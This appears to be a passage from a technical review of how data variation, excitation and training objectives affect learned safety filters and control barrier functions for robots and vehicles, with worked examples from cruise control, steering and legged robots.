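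Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues, in *Least costly identification experiment for control*, instead look for the experiment that uses the least input power and is still good enough. They first calculate, for each frequency, how large the model's error can be before a controller designed from the model might fail on the real system. They then choose the weakest input that keeps the error below that limit with 95% confidence.

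The squared error at a frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the input power there. If a trial experiment leaves an error three times too large at some frequency, the main experiment needs nine times the power at that frequency. Where the error is already smaller than necessary, the main experiment can use less power. In one example, a simulated flexible transmission, the trial used white noise with a variance of 0.1, and the error was too large only at low frequencies. The main experiment needed up to 93 times the power there. For simplicity, it used 93 times the power at all frequencies, and the resulting controller met its specification.

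This resembles the margin argument, except that the error bound varies from place to place, because the permitted error depends on how much damage an error does there.

An experiment should reveal the properties that matter for the intended use and avoid exciting the others unless that is unavoidable. Hjalmarsson (2009), in *System Identification of Complex and Structured Systems*, calls this principle "let sleeping dogs lie". For example, to find out how warm a room eventually gets with the heater at a given setting, one can hold the setting constant. The data won't show how fast the room warms up, but that is irrelevant to the question. In one of Hjalmarsson's control examples, 93% of the models from an experiment designed this way led to acceptable performance, compared with 60% of those from a white-noise experiment.

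### Weighting errors by the loss they cause

All these methods give parameter errors different weights depending on the loss they cause in use. Let δ be the vector of errors in the estimated parameters. A decision based on perfect estimates has the lowest possible loss, so for small errors the extra loss has no linear term and is approximately

½ δᵀHδ.

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the loss at the true parameters. Its entries are large in directions where an error leads to bad decisions, and zero where an error doesn't matter. The extra loss, averaged over the noise, is ½ tr(HP), which is an L-optimality criterion with W proportional to H.

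Suppose a model has 20 parameters, only one of which affects the decision, and an experimenter has 100 units of input power to divide among them. The variance of each estimate is 1 divided by the power given to that parameter. An equal split gives every parameter 5 units and a variance of 0.2, which minimises the sum of the variances. Giving nearly all the power to the relevant parameter reduces its variance to about 0.01. The equal split is best for the model as a whole, but it makes the relevant parameter's variance about 20 times larger than it needs to be, or about 2,000 times larger if the model has 2,000 parameters.

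Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a similar result for linear dynamical systems, where the experimenter can't excite each parameter separately. Their criterion is tr(HΓ⁻¹), where Γ extends the matrix from the definition of excitation to many states and inputs. Multiplying Γ by T/σ² gives the *Fisher information*, the standard measure of how precisely data determine parameters. After T steps, the extra loss is about σ² tr(HΓ⁻¹)/T, and no other way of using the data does substantially better in the worst case over systems close to the true one.

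Both H and Γ depend on the unknown system, so the algorithm works in rounds. It starts with random inputs and estimates the parameters. It then treats those estimates as correct when choosing inputs for the next round, which is twice as long. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the final loss matches that of the best possible experiment.

The paper compares the task-weighted design with designs that aim for the most accurate model overall. The task is *linear quadratic regulation*, which means minimising a running cost made up of the squared state and the squared input. In one family of systems, all d state variables respond to the inputs in the same way, but the cost function penalises deviations in one of them much more heavily. The designs that aim for overall accuracy then have about d times the loss of the task-weighted design, and random inputs have about d² times its loss.

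In another family, one state variable is much easier to excite than the rest. The overall designs put most of their power into the variables that are hard to learn. But the easily excited variable also grows most easily when the controller is slightly wrong, so it accounts for most of the cost. As that variable gets closer to instability, the disadvantage of the overall designs grows without limit. Simulations of 60,000 steps showed the predicted trends in both families.

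A third result concerns logs from systems that already work well, which many safety models are trained on. A controller that keeps its running cost close to the minimum must apply inputs close to the optimal u = Kx, so it rarely explores other inputs. If a new controller is designed from T steps of data from the best such controllers, its extra loss shrinks no faster than 1/√T, compared with 1/T for data from a dedicated experiment. Ignoring constants, 10,000 steps of good operation are therefore about as useful as 100 steps of a well-designed experiment.

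This is consistent with the advice of Gevers and Ljung to run the ideal controller, because the tasks differ. Minimum-variance control puts no penalty on the input, so the car's controller needs only the ratio a/b, and data gathered around the ideal controller are enough to estimate it. Linear quadratic regulation weighs the benefit of each correction against a penalty on the input, so it requires b itself, which these data don't determine.

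The quadratic approximation behind H can be poor when an experiment is short and the errors are still large. *Control-Oriented Identification for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Anderson and Hespanha, 2024) avoids this approximation by simulating the whole process. The method draws possible systems at random, simulates the experiment, designs a controller from the simulated data, and computes its control cost. Gradient descent then adjusts the planned inputs to lower the average cost. One test uses an experiment of only 20 steps on a string of cars that must keep their distance. The method generally produced better controllers than A-optimal and L-optimal designs.

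### Stabilising a system without identifying it

Van Waarde and colleagues study what one can safely conclude from a given data set by considering every system that could have produced it. They call the data *informative* for a property if all of these systems have that property, and informative for a control task if a single controller achieves the task on all of them.

For the steering log, the set contains all pairs (a, b) with a − 1.2b = 0.5. The old controller u = −1.2x gives x′ = 0.5x for every pair, so the log is enough to prove that this controller stabilises the car, although it doesn't determine a or b. For the proposed action u = 0.2 at x = 1, the next position is a + 0.2b = 0.5 + 1.4b. Since b could be anything, the log gives no information about whether this action is safe. At x = 1, only the old controller's action, u = −1.2, can be certified from the log.

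Data can also be enough to stabilise a larger system without being enough to identify it. One of the paper's examples is an unstable system with two state variables and one input, which gives six unknown numbers. Two steps of data provide only four equations, but exactly one feedback rule stabilises every system consistent with them. In general, noise-free data are enough to stabilise a system if the logged states span all directions and some way of combining the logged steps gives stable behaviour.

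A single controller must stabilise every system consistent with the data, even if each system could be stabilised by a controller of its own. Suppose the system has the form x′ = ax + bu, and the only record is that u = 1 at x = 0 led to x′ = 1. Then b = 1 and a is unknown. A stabilising rule u = Kx needs K between −2 and 0 if a is 1, and between 0 and 2 if a is −1, so no single K works for both.

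Linear quadratic regulation requires more from the data. The same paper proves that noise-free data are informative for it only if they identify the system completely, except in a degenerate case where doing nothing is optimal. The steering example shows why. If the cost weights the squared offset and the squared correction equally, the best controller is about u = −0.96x for the true car and about u = 0.05x for the false model with a = 0.2 and b = −0.25. On the real car, the false model's controller makes the offset grow by 12% at each step.

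Identification can also become necessary when the controller observes only some output of the system instead of its full state. If the logged inputs are independent of one another, designing such a stabilising controller from state, input and output data requires the data to meet the full rank condition. Robots that rely on cameras usually observe only outputs.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023) reviews conditions for noisy data and for other control tasks, mostly in linear systems. *Data-Driven Control of Continuous-Time Systems* (Wakaiki, 2025) derives conditions for systems that evolve continuously, without requiring measurements of how fast the state is changing. A log can still be sufficient for stabilising a system without being sufficient for identifying it.

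### From linear systems to neural safety models

A neural safety model satisfies few of the assumptions behind these theorems, which mostly require linear dynamics, a directly measured state and a set of candidate models that includes the true one. Wagenmaker and colleagues extend some of their results to nonlinear systems, but only where the observations are linear in the unknown parameters. The theorems also assume a smooth loss. A filter's decision switches abruptly between accepting and refusing, so a small error in the model often has no effect but occasionally causes a crash.

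The rank condition has no direct equivalent for neural networks. Swapping two hidden units changes a network's parameters but none of its predictions, so data never determine the parameters uniquely. This does no harm, but it matters whether the data determine the network's predictions for the actions the filter has to judge.

The idea of a set of models consistent with the data doesn't depend on linearity, so it also applies to neural networks. If a robot always took the same action in a given kind of situation, many networks will fit its log equally well but make different predictions about the actions it never took. Engineers can look for these differences by training several networks from different random starting weights. But the networks may all make the same wrong prediction, since the same training method tends to favour the same solutions.

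When several solutions fit the log, it can matter a great deal which one training favours. In the steering example, gradient descent starting from a = b = 0 converges to a ≈ 0.205 and b ≈ −0.246, which is almost exactly the false model. It finds the smallest parameters that fit the log, and in this case b has the wrong sign. Training a neural network favours different solutions, and the network can also learn from similar situations in which the robot acted differently. It may do better or worse than the linear model, and a test on the old log won't show which.

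Prior knowledge can replace some of the missing data. If engineers know from the design of the steering system that b is at least 0.4, the log is enough to reject u = 0.2 at x = 1, because the next position is at least 0.5 + 1.4 × 0.4 = 1.06. The result therefore depends on the assumptions built into the model as well as the data, and strong, correct assumptions reduce how much the data must vary.

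Someone who holds the accuracy view can correctly reply that the steering model is simply inaccurate, and that a test set with varied actions would have revealed this. On both views, the errors that matter are those on the actions the filter judges, but the remedies differ. If the problem is a poor fit, training a better network on the same log should improve the filter. If the problem is missing variation in the log, a better network should not help, but training the old network on a log of the same size with more varied inputs should.

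The training data also have to vary in more than the system's own actions. In Zhou and colleagues' calibration data, the car's own inputs varied enough, but the car in front never braked hard.

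## Which data a safety filter needs

A filter needs at least one action that keeps the system safe, and enough data to justify confidence that this action works. It doesn't need data on the effect of every possible action. *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) turns this requirement into a test that a filter can run at every step.

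### The feasibility test

Their example is adaptive cruise control. A car drives at speed v, a distance z behind another car, and must keep a gap of at least 1.8v, the distance it covers in 1.8 seconds. The *barrier function* B = z − 1.8v is the spare gap in metres, which is positive as long as the car is safe. The filter accepts an input u (the force on the wheels) only if it satisfies the barrier condition, which in its simplest form is

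dB/dt ≥ −cB,

where c is a positive constant. If c is 0.5 per second, the spare gap may shrink at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 metres, but only at 0.5 m/s when it is 1 metre. At zero it may not shrink at all, so a car that always meets the condition never gets too close.

To check the condition, the filter has to predict dB/dt for each input. Castañeda and colleagues start from an approximate model of the car and learn the error in its prediction with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives every prediction a mean and a standard deviation σ. The variance σ² is a quadratic function of the input, so for strong inputs σ grows roughly in proportion to the input's size. The filter then requires the condition to hold even in a pessimistic case:

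predicted dB/dt − βσ ≥ −cB.

The factor β is large enough that, with a chosen high probability, the true value is never more than βσ away from the prediction.

Braking harder therefore raises the predicted rate but also widens the uncertainty. Suppose the spare gap is zero and the car is closing at 3 m/s. Each m/s² of braking raises dB/dt by 1.8 m/s, because the required gap shrinks as the car slows down. With an exact model, braking at 1.7 m/s² is enough. If βσ grows by 1.2 m/s for each m/s² of braking, the pessimistic prediction rises by only 0.6 m/s, and the filter has to brake at 5 m/s². If βσ grows by 2 m/s for each m/s², harder braking lowers the pessimistic prediction, so the filter finds no acceptable input even though the brakes work.

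With several inputs, let w be the vector of their predicted effects on dB/dt, and let Σ be the matrix that describes how fast the variance grows in each direction of the input. The test is whether the smallest eigenvalue of

β²Σ − wwᵀ

is negative. For an input direction e of length 1, this matrix gives β²eᵀΣe − (wᵀe)², the squared growth of the uncertainty minus the squared known effect on safety. A negative eigenvalue means that in some direction the known effect outweighs the uncertainty, so a strong enough input in that direction satisfies the condition. In the braking example, the two uncertain cases give 1.2² − 1.8² = −1.8, which passes, and 2² − 1.8² = 0.76, which fails.

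A filter that fails the test can still have an acceptable input now, such as coasting when the car is far behind the next one. But the filter has no reliable safe action for when the gap closes. The test requires less than persistent excitation, because the data have to determine the input's effect in only one useful direction.

### Probing the brakes before they are needed

Data collected while a policy performs its task can fail this test exactly when the filter has to act. While the car in front is far away, the filter leaves the controller alone, and the controller tracks its target speed. The logged driving forces then depend almost entirely on the car's speed. As in the steering log, the effect of the input cannot be separated from everything else in such data, here the rolling resistance. The uncertainty about braking stays high, but this doesn't matter until the car catches up and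 the filter has to brake.

Castañeda and colleagues address this by trying out the safe direction early. Their algorithm computes the eigenvalue at every step. While the eigenvalue stays below a threshold slightly under zero, the filter works normally. When it rises to the threshold, the car brakes briefly, and the algorithm adds the measured response to its data. This is called *event-triggered* probing because the algorithm probes only when uncertainty makes it necessary. The algorithm also takes measurements at regular intervals, whatever the controller is doing.

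In their simulation, the car in front drives at a constant 14 m/s. The controlled car starts 100 metres behind it at 20 m/s, with a target speed of 24 m/s and no prior data. Its approximate model has errors in the mass and the rolling resistance. On the open road, the eigenvalue approached zero several times, and brief braking brought it back down each time. When the controlled car caught up with the one in front, the filter kept the required gap.

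Without the probes, the same filter failed, even though it still took the regular measurements. Its eigenvalue soon became positive, and when the gap closed, the filter had no acceptable input. A filter that relied only on the approximate model also let the car get too close. When the filter started with an informative data set, it kept the car safe without probes.

The runs with and without probes used the same learning method and the same controller, so the comparison supports the view that the filter's performance depends on the data. However, the comparison covers only one simulated scenario with two state variables, and the probes occasionally make the car brake on an open road. The method also needs more prior knowledge than "no prior data" suggests. It assumes a barrier function that is valid for the real car, and the filter must already pass the test at the start.

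Another weakness of the proof is that it lets the probing input be as large as necessary, although real brakes and motors have limits. Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues criticise earlier event-triggered methods for this in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* (2024). They calculate a finite input strong enough to make each measurement informative. Their method also works when the computer can change the input only at fixed intervals.

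### Recovering a safe action

A filter that starts with no reliable safe action needs a different approach. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of the uncertainty term when no input passes the pessimistic test. The algorithm then picks the input with the best optimistic prediction, which is the predicted effect on safety plus the uncertainty margin. If the input works as well as predicted, the system moves away from danger. If it doesn't, the measurement corrects the model, and the algorithm tries something else.

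A finite number of measurements is provably enough to restore an acceptable input. The system's state can change only at a limited speed, so it takes some minimum time to reach the edge of the safe set, and the algorithm has to finish all its measurements within that time. If the edge is at least 2 seconds away and the algorithm needs 1,000 measurements, it must take at least 500 per second.

In simulation, a cruise control with no prior model regained an acceptable input after about 6 seconds, and a quadrotor did so after about 2 seconds, both before reaching the edge of the safe region. Both could take 100,000 measurements per second, which Capone and colleagues acknowledge is a high rate for many applications. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how fast the state changes and a barrier function that some input can satisfy with a margin.

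They then capped the sampling rate and compared their optimistic inputs with random ones, which are persistently exciting, in 100 simulations from different starting states. The optimistic inputs failed less often and needed less data. This agrees with Wagenmaker and colleagues' results on task-weighted experiments.

### Data from the edge of the unsafe set

The choice of states matters as well as the choice of inputs. A small error in the learned reachability value changes the filter's decision only near the edge of the unsafe set, so the most useful data come from there. In these states, one available action may be safe and another unsafe, and ordinary data contain few of them.

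Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, compute these states instead of waiting for them to occur. Their car races around an oval track and must stay within 3 metres of the centre line. A car that only just stays on the track touches its edge while moving parallel to it, because any outward motion would carry it off. The method finds these points of contact and runs the equations of motion backwards in time from them. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions from optimal control theory, supplies the steering and torque commands along the way. The resulting trajectories show, for example, how fast the car can be going some seconds before a bend and still get round it.

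The researchers trained networks to learn the value from eight state variables, always drawing 40% of the training states from the interior of the track. In the new method, the other 60% came from the barely safe trajectories, which follow the edge of the unsafe set. In the baseline, they came from uniform sampling at the edge of the track, which is the edge of the failure set. The failure rates below are averages over four networks each.

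| Network and training | Uniform samples at the track's edge | Barely safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 30,000 epochs | 66% | 30% |
| Three layers, 30,000 epochs | 50% | 45% |
| Three layers, 70,000 epochs, looking 4.5 seconds ahead | 35% | 16% |
| Three layers, 70,000 epochs, looking 6 seconds ahead | 47% | 36% |

The networks in each row have the same size and amount of training, so the difference comes from the choice of states. But the gap narrowed with longer training, as failure rates fell to 8%. Better data therefore partly replaced extra training that could have produced a similar result on its own, which is also consistent with the accuracy view.

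The experiment also does not test excitation, because Dallas and colleagues knew the equations of motion, including how the car responds to steering. The samples determined only where the network fitted those equations most closely. A learned filter of this kind also kept a human-driven car on a real oval track, slowing it from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the turns, but that test did not compare the two ways of sampling.

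### How a working filter censors its data

Once a filter is in use, it also limits the data available for training its replacement. When it blocks an action, the system carries out the fallback instead, so the log records the outcome of the fallback but not what the blocked action would have done.

A safety filter's wrongful refusals are much harder to correct than its wrongful approvals. If the filter approves a harmful action, the log records the harm, and engineers can retrain the model on it. If it refuses a safe action, the log doesn't reveal the error, because the action was never taken. Labelling every refused action as harmful would make matters worse, because it would train the next model on the old model's mistakes.

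An effective filter also makes failures scarce in the data. Suppose the nominal policy would fail on one trip in 100, and the filter prevents 99% of these failures. Over 10,000 trips, the log would then contain about one failure instead of 100, along with 99 close calls that ended well. A model trained on this log to predict harm from the state alone could learn to treat close calls as harmless, even though the interventions prevented the harm. To avoid this, the model has to account for the actions that followed, and the log has to record them.

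A common approach is to run the filter, label the states it visits, retrain it, and repeat until the training data match the states it encounters in use. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, point out that this can be expensive and dangerous because the system relies on a partly trained filter while collecting new data.

The danger matters less in simulation. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a filter and a task policy together and keep the data varied in two ways. They keep a large store of earlier experience, so that unsafe and nearly unsafe moments remain available after the filter has learned to prevent them. They also let the fallback policy act for part of some trajectories. The filter and its safety critic learn from these trajectories, but the task policy does not.

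To test the effect of removing the fallback's data, the researchers replaced them with data from more runs of the filtered task policy. In one task, an object moving on a line had to stay within 1 metre of the centre, while the reward drew it outside. Among episodes that started where safety was possible, the share that stayed safe fell from 100% to an average of 83.9%, with a standard deviation of 27.9 points across three training runs. A spread that large is possible only if two runs stayed almost perfectly safe and the third fell to about 52%. In a second task, with a simulated car, the share fell from 100% to 97.7%. Removing the fallback's data therefore made training unreliable, but it did not ruin every filter.

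Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the critic had to evaluate actions unlike those in its data. Its training target at each step includes the value of the fallback's action in the next state. If the fallback rarely acts, the critic's estimate of that value is largely a guess. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of data on the fallback's own actions, but does not measure how much worse a filter is for having no data on the outcomes of the actions it refuses.

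Another of their variants suggests that having more data from dangerous situations is not always better. When the task policy trained without experiencing the filter's corrections, it tended to propose more unsafe actions, and these filled the store of experience. The share of safe episodes fell to 97.5% in the first task and 98.4% in the second, possibly because the filter became harder to learn.

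### Guarantees without excitation

Some methods guarantee safety even if the data never reveal the unknown parameters. Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, considers systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + F(x)θ + G(x)u,

where the functions f, F and G are known and θ is a list of unknown constants, such as drag coefficients, with a known upper limit on their size. The controller acts on its current estimate of θ and keeps adjusting it. The proof tracks a quantity that works like an energy:

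E = −ln(B/(1 + B)) + κW + ½ eᵀΓ⁻¹e.

Here B is the barrier function, W measures the distance from the control target, e is the error in the estimate of θ, and κ and Γ are weights. The first term becomes infinite as B approaches zero, so the system stays safe as long as E is finite. The unknown error e could make E grow in ways the controller cannot predict, so Kamaldar chooses a rule for updating the estimate that cancels these effects. The remaining effects can raise E only at a limited rate, so E cannot become infinite in a finite time and B never reaches zero, even if the estimate never becomes correct.

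This happened in a cruise-control simulation with unknown drag. The car's speed varied too little to identify the three drag coefficients, and the estimates did not converge. The car still always kept the required gap, with at least 0.17 metres to spare and 0.53 metres on average. A robust controller, which allows for the worst possible drag at every moment, was also safe but left an average of 6.27 metres to spare.

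The method requires knowing G, the effect of the input, in advance. Castañeda and colleagues' probes are meant to provide this knowledge. In the steering example, the method would require knowing b, and the existing log would then be enough to determine a.

The unknown parameters must also stay constant and enter the equations linearly, and the barrier function must be valid for the real system. The proof that an acceptable input always exists places no limit on how strong that input can be. In the simulation, the car stayed safe with braking and acceleration limited to a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, but the theorem does not guarantee safety under such a limit.

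### Avoiding unfamiliar states

Tabbara and Sibai use a different method for cases where engineers must work from a fixed log of data. They train a neural barrier function to be positive at states labelled safe, negative at states labelled unsafe, and to satisfy the barrier condition along the recorded safe steps. They also add a penalty for unfamiliar states. At each safe state in the log, they sample random actions, predict the resulting states, and push down the highest barrier values among them. The other training terms keep the values high at recorded safe states, so the filter favours states where it has data.

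In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. Speeding added to a cost, and a cost below 1 counted as safe. Averaged over five nominal policies, the cost was 1.49 with no filter and 2.34 with an ordinary neural barrier function trained on the fixed log, so that filter made the robot less safe. The conservative version cut the average cost to 0.59, while the average reward fell only from 0.32 to 0.30. With one of the five policies, however, the cost was still 1.40.

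For a hopping robot, the ordinary filter reduced the cost from 0.74 to 0.39, and the conservative one reduced it to 0.31. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the penalty mattered more for the swimmer because it may have strayed further from its training data. In a navigation task with camera images, a policy that imitated the recorded behaviour collided in 36% of runs and reached the goal in 98% without a filter. With the ordinary filter, it collided in 6% of runs and reached the goal in 68%. With the conservative filter, it had no collisions and reached the goal in 86% of runs.

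The approach needs a log of labeled safe and unsafe trajectories, and it offers no formal guarantee. It may also reject actions that lead to safe but unfamiliar states. It does not solve the problem of the steering log either. If the true dynamics are unknown, the filter has to predict where an action leads with a model learned from the same data. The false steering model predicts that the unsafe correction will put the car in a state well within the range of the log, so a penalty on unfamiliar states would not prevent that correction.

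## The view that the model is trained and judged on the wrong quantity

Even a model that fits varied data well can make a poor filter if it has learned to predict the wrong thing. Engineers usually train a model to predict the next state and judge it by how accurate its predictions are. A filter has the narrower task of identifying which of the currently available actions will avoid harm.

### Objective mismatch

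In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, then picks the actions with the highest predicted reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that training raises the model's *likelihood*, the probability it gives to the next states that really occurred, but the controller, which picks the actions, needs a model that leads to high reward. They called this *objective mismatch*.

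To measure it, they collected 1,000 models for cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. They compared each model's likelihood on three kinds of data with the average reward that a controller using the model earned over ten trials. On data from expert runs, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more. On data covering the whole state space, there was no clear trend. This partly supports the accuracy view, since more accurate models tended to earn more reward when the test data resembled good behaviour, but accuracy on a broad held-out test was a poor guide to which model would control best.

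In one experiment with cartpole models trained on data from the whole state space, the reward peaked at a very different point in training from the validation score. Choosing the model with the best validation score would therefore not have produced the best controller.

They also took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They altered only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. A high likelihood therefore doesn't guarantee good control. Because the researchers were searching for a bad model, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

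Conversely, a model with large errors can be harmless if the policy never visits the states where they occur, as *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) explains.

There is a theoretical argument for training on accuracy, but the guarantee it gives is weak. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a bound on the error in a policy's predicted return, which is its discounted sum of rewards. The error is at most

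(√2 γR/(1 − γ)²) × (√ε + 2√η).

Here R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. The model's average error on the logged data is at most ε, and η limits how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is about 14,000R. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no return can exceed 100R, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.00005, even if the policy hasn't changed.

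### Four kinds of remedy

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that try to bring the model's training closer to its use, and sorted them into four groups.

*Distribution correction* gives more weight to the training data that matter for the current policy. Lambert and colleagues similarly gave more weight to data near an expert's trajectory. This helped when there was little data, but it requires knowing a good trajectory in advance. Models trained only on points very close to that trajectory did worse, because the controller strayed from it.

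*Value equivalence* requires the model to predict states with the right value, even if it gets other details wrong. If two positions in a lane are equally good, confusing them does no harm. One method in this group multiplies each component of the prediction error by the sensitivity of the value to that component. In tests with large networks, it found solutions similar to those of ordinary training. It did better than ordinary training when the model could not learn everything, either because the network was small or because the state included irrelevant variables.

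*Differentiable planning* includes the planner in the training loop and adjusts the model to improve the resulting plans. *Control as inference* derives the objectives for the model and the policy from a single probabilistic inference problem.

Eysenbach and colleagues' method belongs to this last group. The model and the policy both maximise a quantity that rewards success and penalises transitions that are likelier in the model than in reality. This quantity is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true expected return, so raising it raises the minimum expected return that the method guarantees. The ideal model under this objective is deliberately optimistic, because it multiplies each trajectory's true probability by its return and rescales the results to sum to one. If two trajectories are equally likely and have returns of 9 and 1, the model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The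 penalty corrects for this optimism during training, but a safety filter that used the model on its own would underestimate the danger.

### Projection-to-state safety

For filters built on barrier functions, one can calculate exactly which part of the model's error matters. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, write the true rate of change of the state as the model's prediction plus an error d. The rate of change of the barrier function B is then

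dB/dt = predicted dB/dt + ∇B · d.

The gradient ∇B gives the change in B per unit change in each state variable. The model's error affects the barrier condition only through the last term, the *projected disturbance* δ.

Suppose the filter always finds an action for which the predicted dB/dt is at least −cB, and δ never exceeds D in size. The true dB/dt is then at least −cB − D. If B falls to −D/c, this lower limit is zero, so B cannot fall further. The system may leave the safe set, but it stays within a slightly larger set where B ≥ −D/c, a property called *projection-to-state safety*. For example, with c = 0.5 per second and D = 0.1, B never falls below −0.2.

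At a state where the gradient is (1, 0), an error of (0, 1) gives δ = 0, so it has no effect on the barrier condition. An error of (0.1, 0) is ten times smaller but gives δ = 0.1, which can take the system out of the safe set. The harmless error still contributes 100 times as much to the mean squared error. At a state where the gradient points in a different direction, the error of (0, 1) could matter.

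Errors in different variables can also cancel out. In the cruise-control example, B = z − 1.8v, so the gradient with respect to the gap z and the speed v is (1, −1.8). If the gap grows 1.8 m/s faster than predicted and the car accelerates 1 m/s² more than predicted, the two errors have no net effect on B. If the only error is that the car accelerates 0.5 m/s² more than predicted, the spare gap shrinks 0.9 m/s faster than the filter's model predicts. As in task-weighted input design, errors are weighted by their effect on the decision, but here the weights come from the barrier function.

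Taylor and colleagues tested the idea on a Segway, in simulation and on a real machine, by learning a correction to the predicted dB/dt. In both cases the largest projected disturbance shrank and the lower limit on B rose. However, they calculated each limit after the run, from the largest disturbance on a single trajectory. The results show that learning reduced the relevant error, but do not guarantee that the limit will hold on later runs.

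*Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a two-legged robot that had to place its feet on stepping stones. The robot can't try widely varied movements without falling and damaging itself, so its data lack excitation. The researchers therefore learned only δ for each barrier function, and not how each input affects the robot. After two rounds of walking and retraining, the largest violation of the barriers had fallen from 9.2 cm to 1.9 cm. The real stones were 10 cm wide, but the controller used a width of 8 cm to allow for the remaining error.

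In simulation, where the robot's limbs had ten times the inertia assumed in the model, three rounds reduced the largest violation from 2.0 cm to 0.3 cm. A fixed worst-case margin also kept the robot safe, but it made the robot bend too far and put its feet down hard. These comparisons show that correcting the model helps, but not whether learning the whole model error from the same data would have worked as well.

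### Detection and within-state ranking

A safety critic can also be accurate at *detection*, which means telling dangerous situations from harmless ones across a dataset. But the filter needs *within-state ranking*, which means telling which of several actions available in one situation is safe.

For example, a car might have 100 candidate actions in each of two states. When it is approaching a bend too fast, 80 of them are unsafe. When it is on an empty straight, 5 are unsafe. A score that depends only on the state gives every action 0.80 in the first state and 0.05 in the second.

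Together the states have 85 unsafe and 115 safe actions, which form 9,775 pairs of one unsafe and one safe action. The unsafe action has the higher score in 80 × 95 = 7,600 pairs. The scores tie in 80 × 20 + 5 × 95 = 2,075 pairs, which count as half, so the AUROC is (7,600 + 1,037.5)/9,775, or about 0.88. The score is also perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the actions with a score of 0.80 are unsafe. But all actions in the same state have the same score, so the AUROC within each state is 0.5.

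With a threshold of 0.5, this filter catches 80 of the 85 unsafe actions and refuses only 20 of the 115 safe ones. But in the first state it refuses every action, and the score doesn't help find a replacement. If the fallback is the action with the lowest score, the filter has to choose among 100 tied actions, 80 of which are unsafe.

A model can also rank actions correctly within each state and still have a poor pooled AUROC. Suppose safe and unsafe actions score 0.1 and 0.2 in the first state, and 0.3 and 0.4 in the second. The pooled AUROC is only 0.22, far worse than chance, yet the action with the lowest score is safe in both states. Which ability a filter needs depends on how it intervenes. If stopping is always safe, a filter that only stops the car needs just detection, but one that has to pick another way through the bend needs within-state ranking. Researchers have begun to measure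 this ranking ability separately in critics for robots.

When most of the variation in harm is between states, ordinary training first rewards a model for detecting dangerous states. Predicting the overall harm rate of 42.5% for every action gives a mean squared error of 0.244. Predicting from the state alone reduces this to 0.104, so a model can remove 58% of the error without learning anything about the actions.

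In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) directly learn the quantity that the filter compares. It is a function of the state and action together, and it is at most zero when an action is acceptable, so the filter needs no model of the dynamics during use. The function is a kind of safety critic, and for some versions they prove how large a margin it needs.

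One of these versions starts from a known barrier function. Suppose there is always an action that preserves at least half of the remaining distance to the edge of the safe set, as measured by the barrier function, and the learned function is never off by more than ε. The filter then keeps the system within its limits if the designer tightens those limits by 2ε in advance and lets the filter accept actions with a learned value of up to 3ε. Without this allowance, errors could make the filter refuse every action.

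This resembles the margin argument, but the error is now in the filter's evaluation of each action, so the bound must hold for every action as well as every state. The versions with a guarantee require either a known barrier function or a controller already known to be safe. The reinforcement learning version has no guarantee. Learning about actions as well as states also takes many more samples, and collecting them inevitably involves taking some unsafe actions.

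### Representations that leave out the hazard

A robot with a camera usually has an encoder that compresses each image into a *latent*, a list of numbers. Its world model predicts the next latent from the current one and the action. The encoder and world model often learn together, so training can lower the prediction error by dropping hard-to-predict information from the latent, even if that information matters for safety.

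Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* that prediction can be perfect even after such a loss of information. Suppose steering left and steering right lead to different places, but the encoder gives both places the same latent. The predictor is then exactly right if it outputs that latent for both actions. But a network that infers the action from the latents before and after it cannot tell left from right. If left is −1, right is +1 and both are equally common, its best guess is 0, with a squared error of 1.

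Shi and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to make actions predictable as well. In a simulated pushing task with scenes in 24 different appearances, the share of successful plans rose from 9.1% to 77.2%. With a single appearance, it rose from 72.2% to 87.5%. When they shuffled the action labels in the 24-appearance task, success fell to 9.4%, so the gain came from the correct labels and not merely from the added network. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of candidate plans also rose, from about 0.16 to 0.40. These were planning tasks without safety limits, and the researchers did not check directly whether the weaker encoders had merged different outcomes.

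Mootz and colleagues studied the same kind of loss in safety filters. If a safe case and an unsafe case have the same latent and proposed action, any filter that uses only those two inputs must treat the cases alike. To keep its miss rate low, the filter then has to refuse many safe actions.

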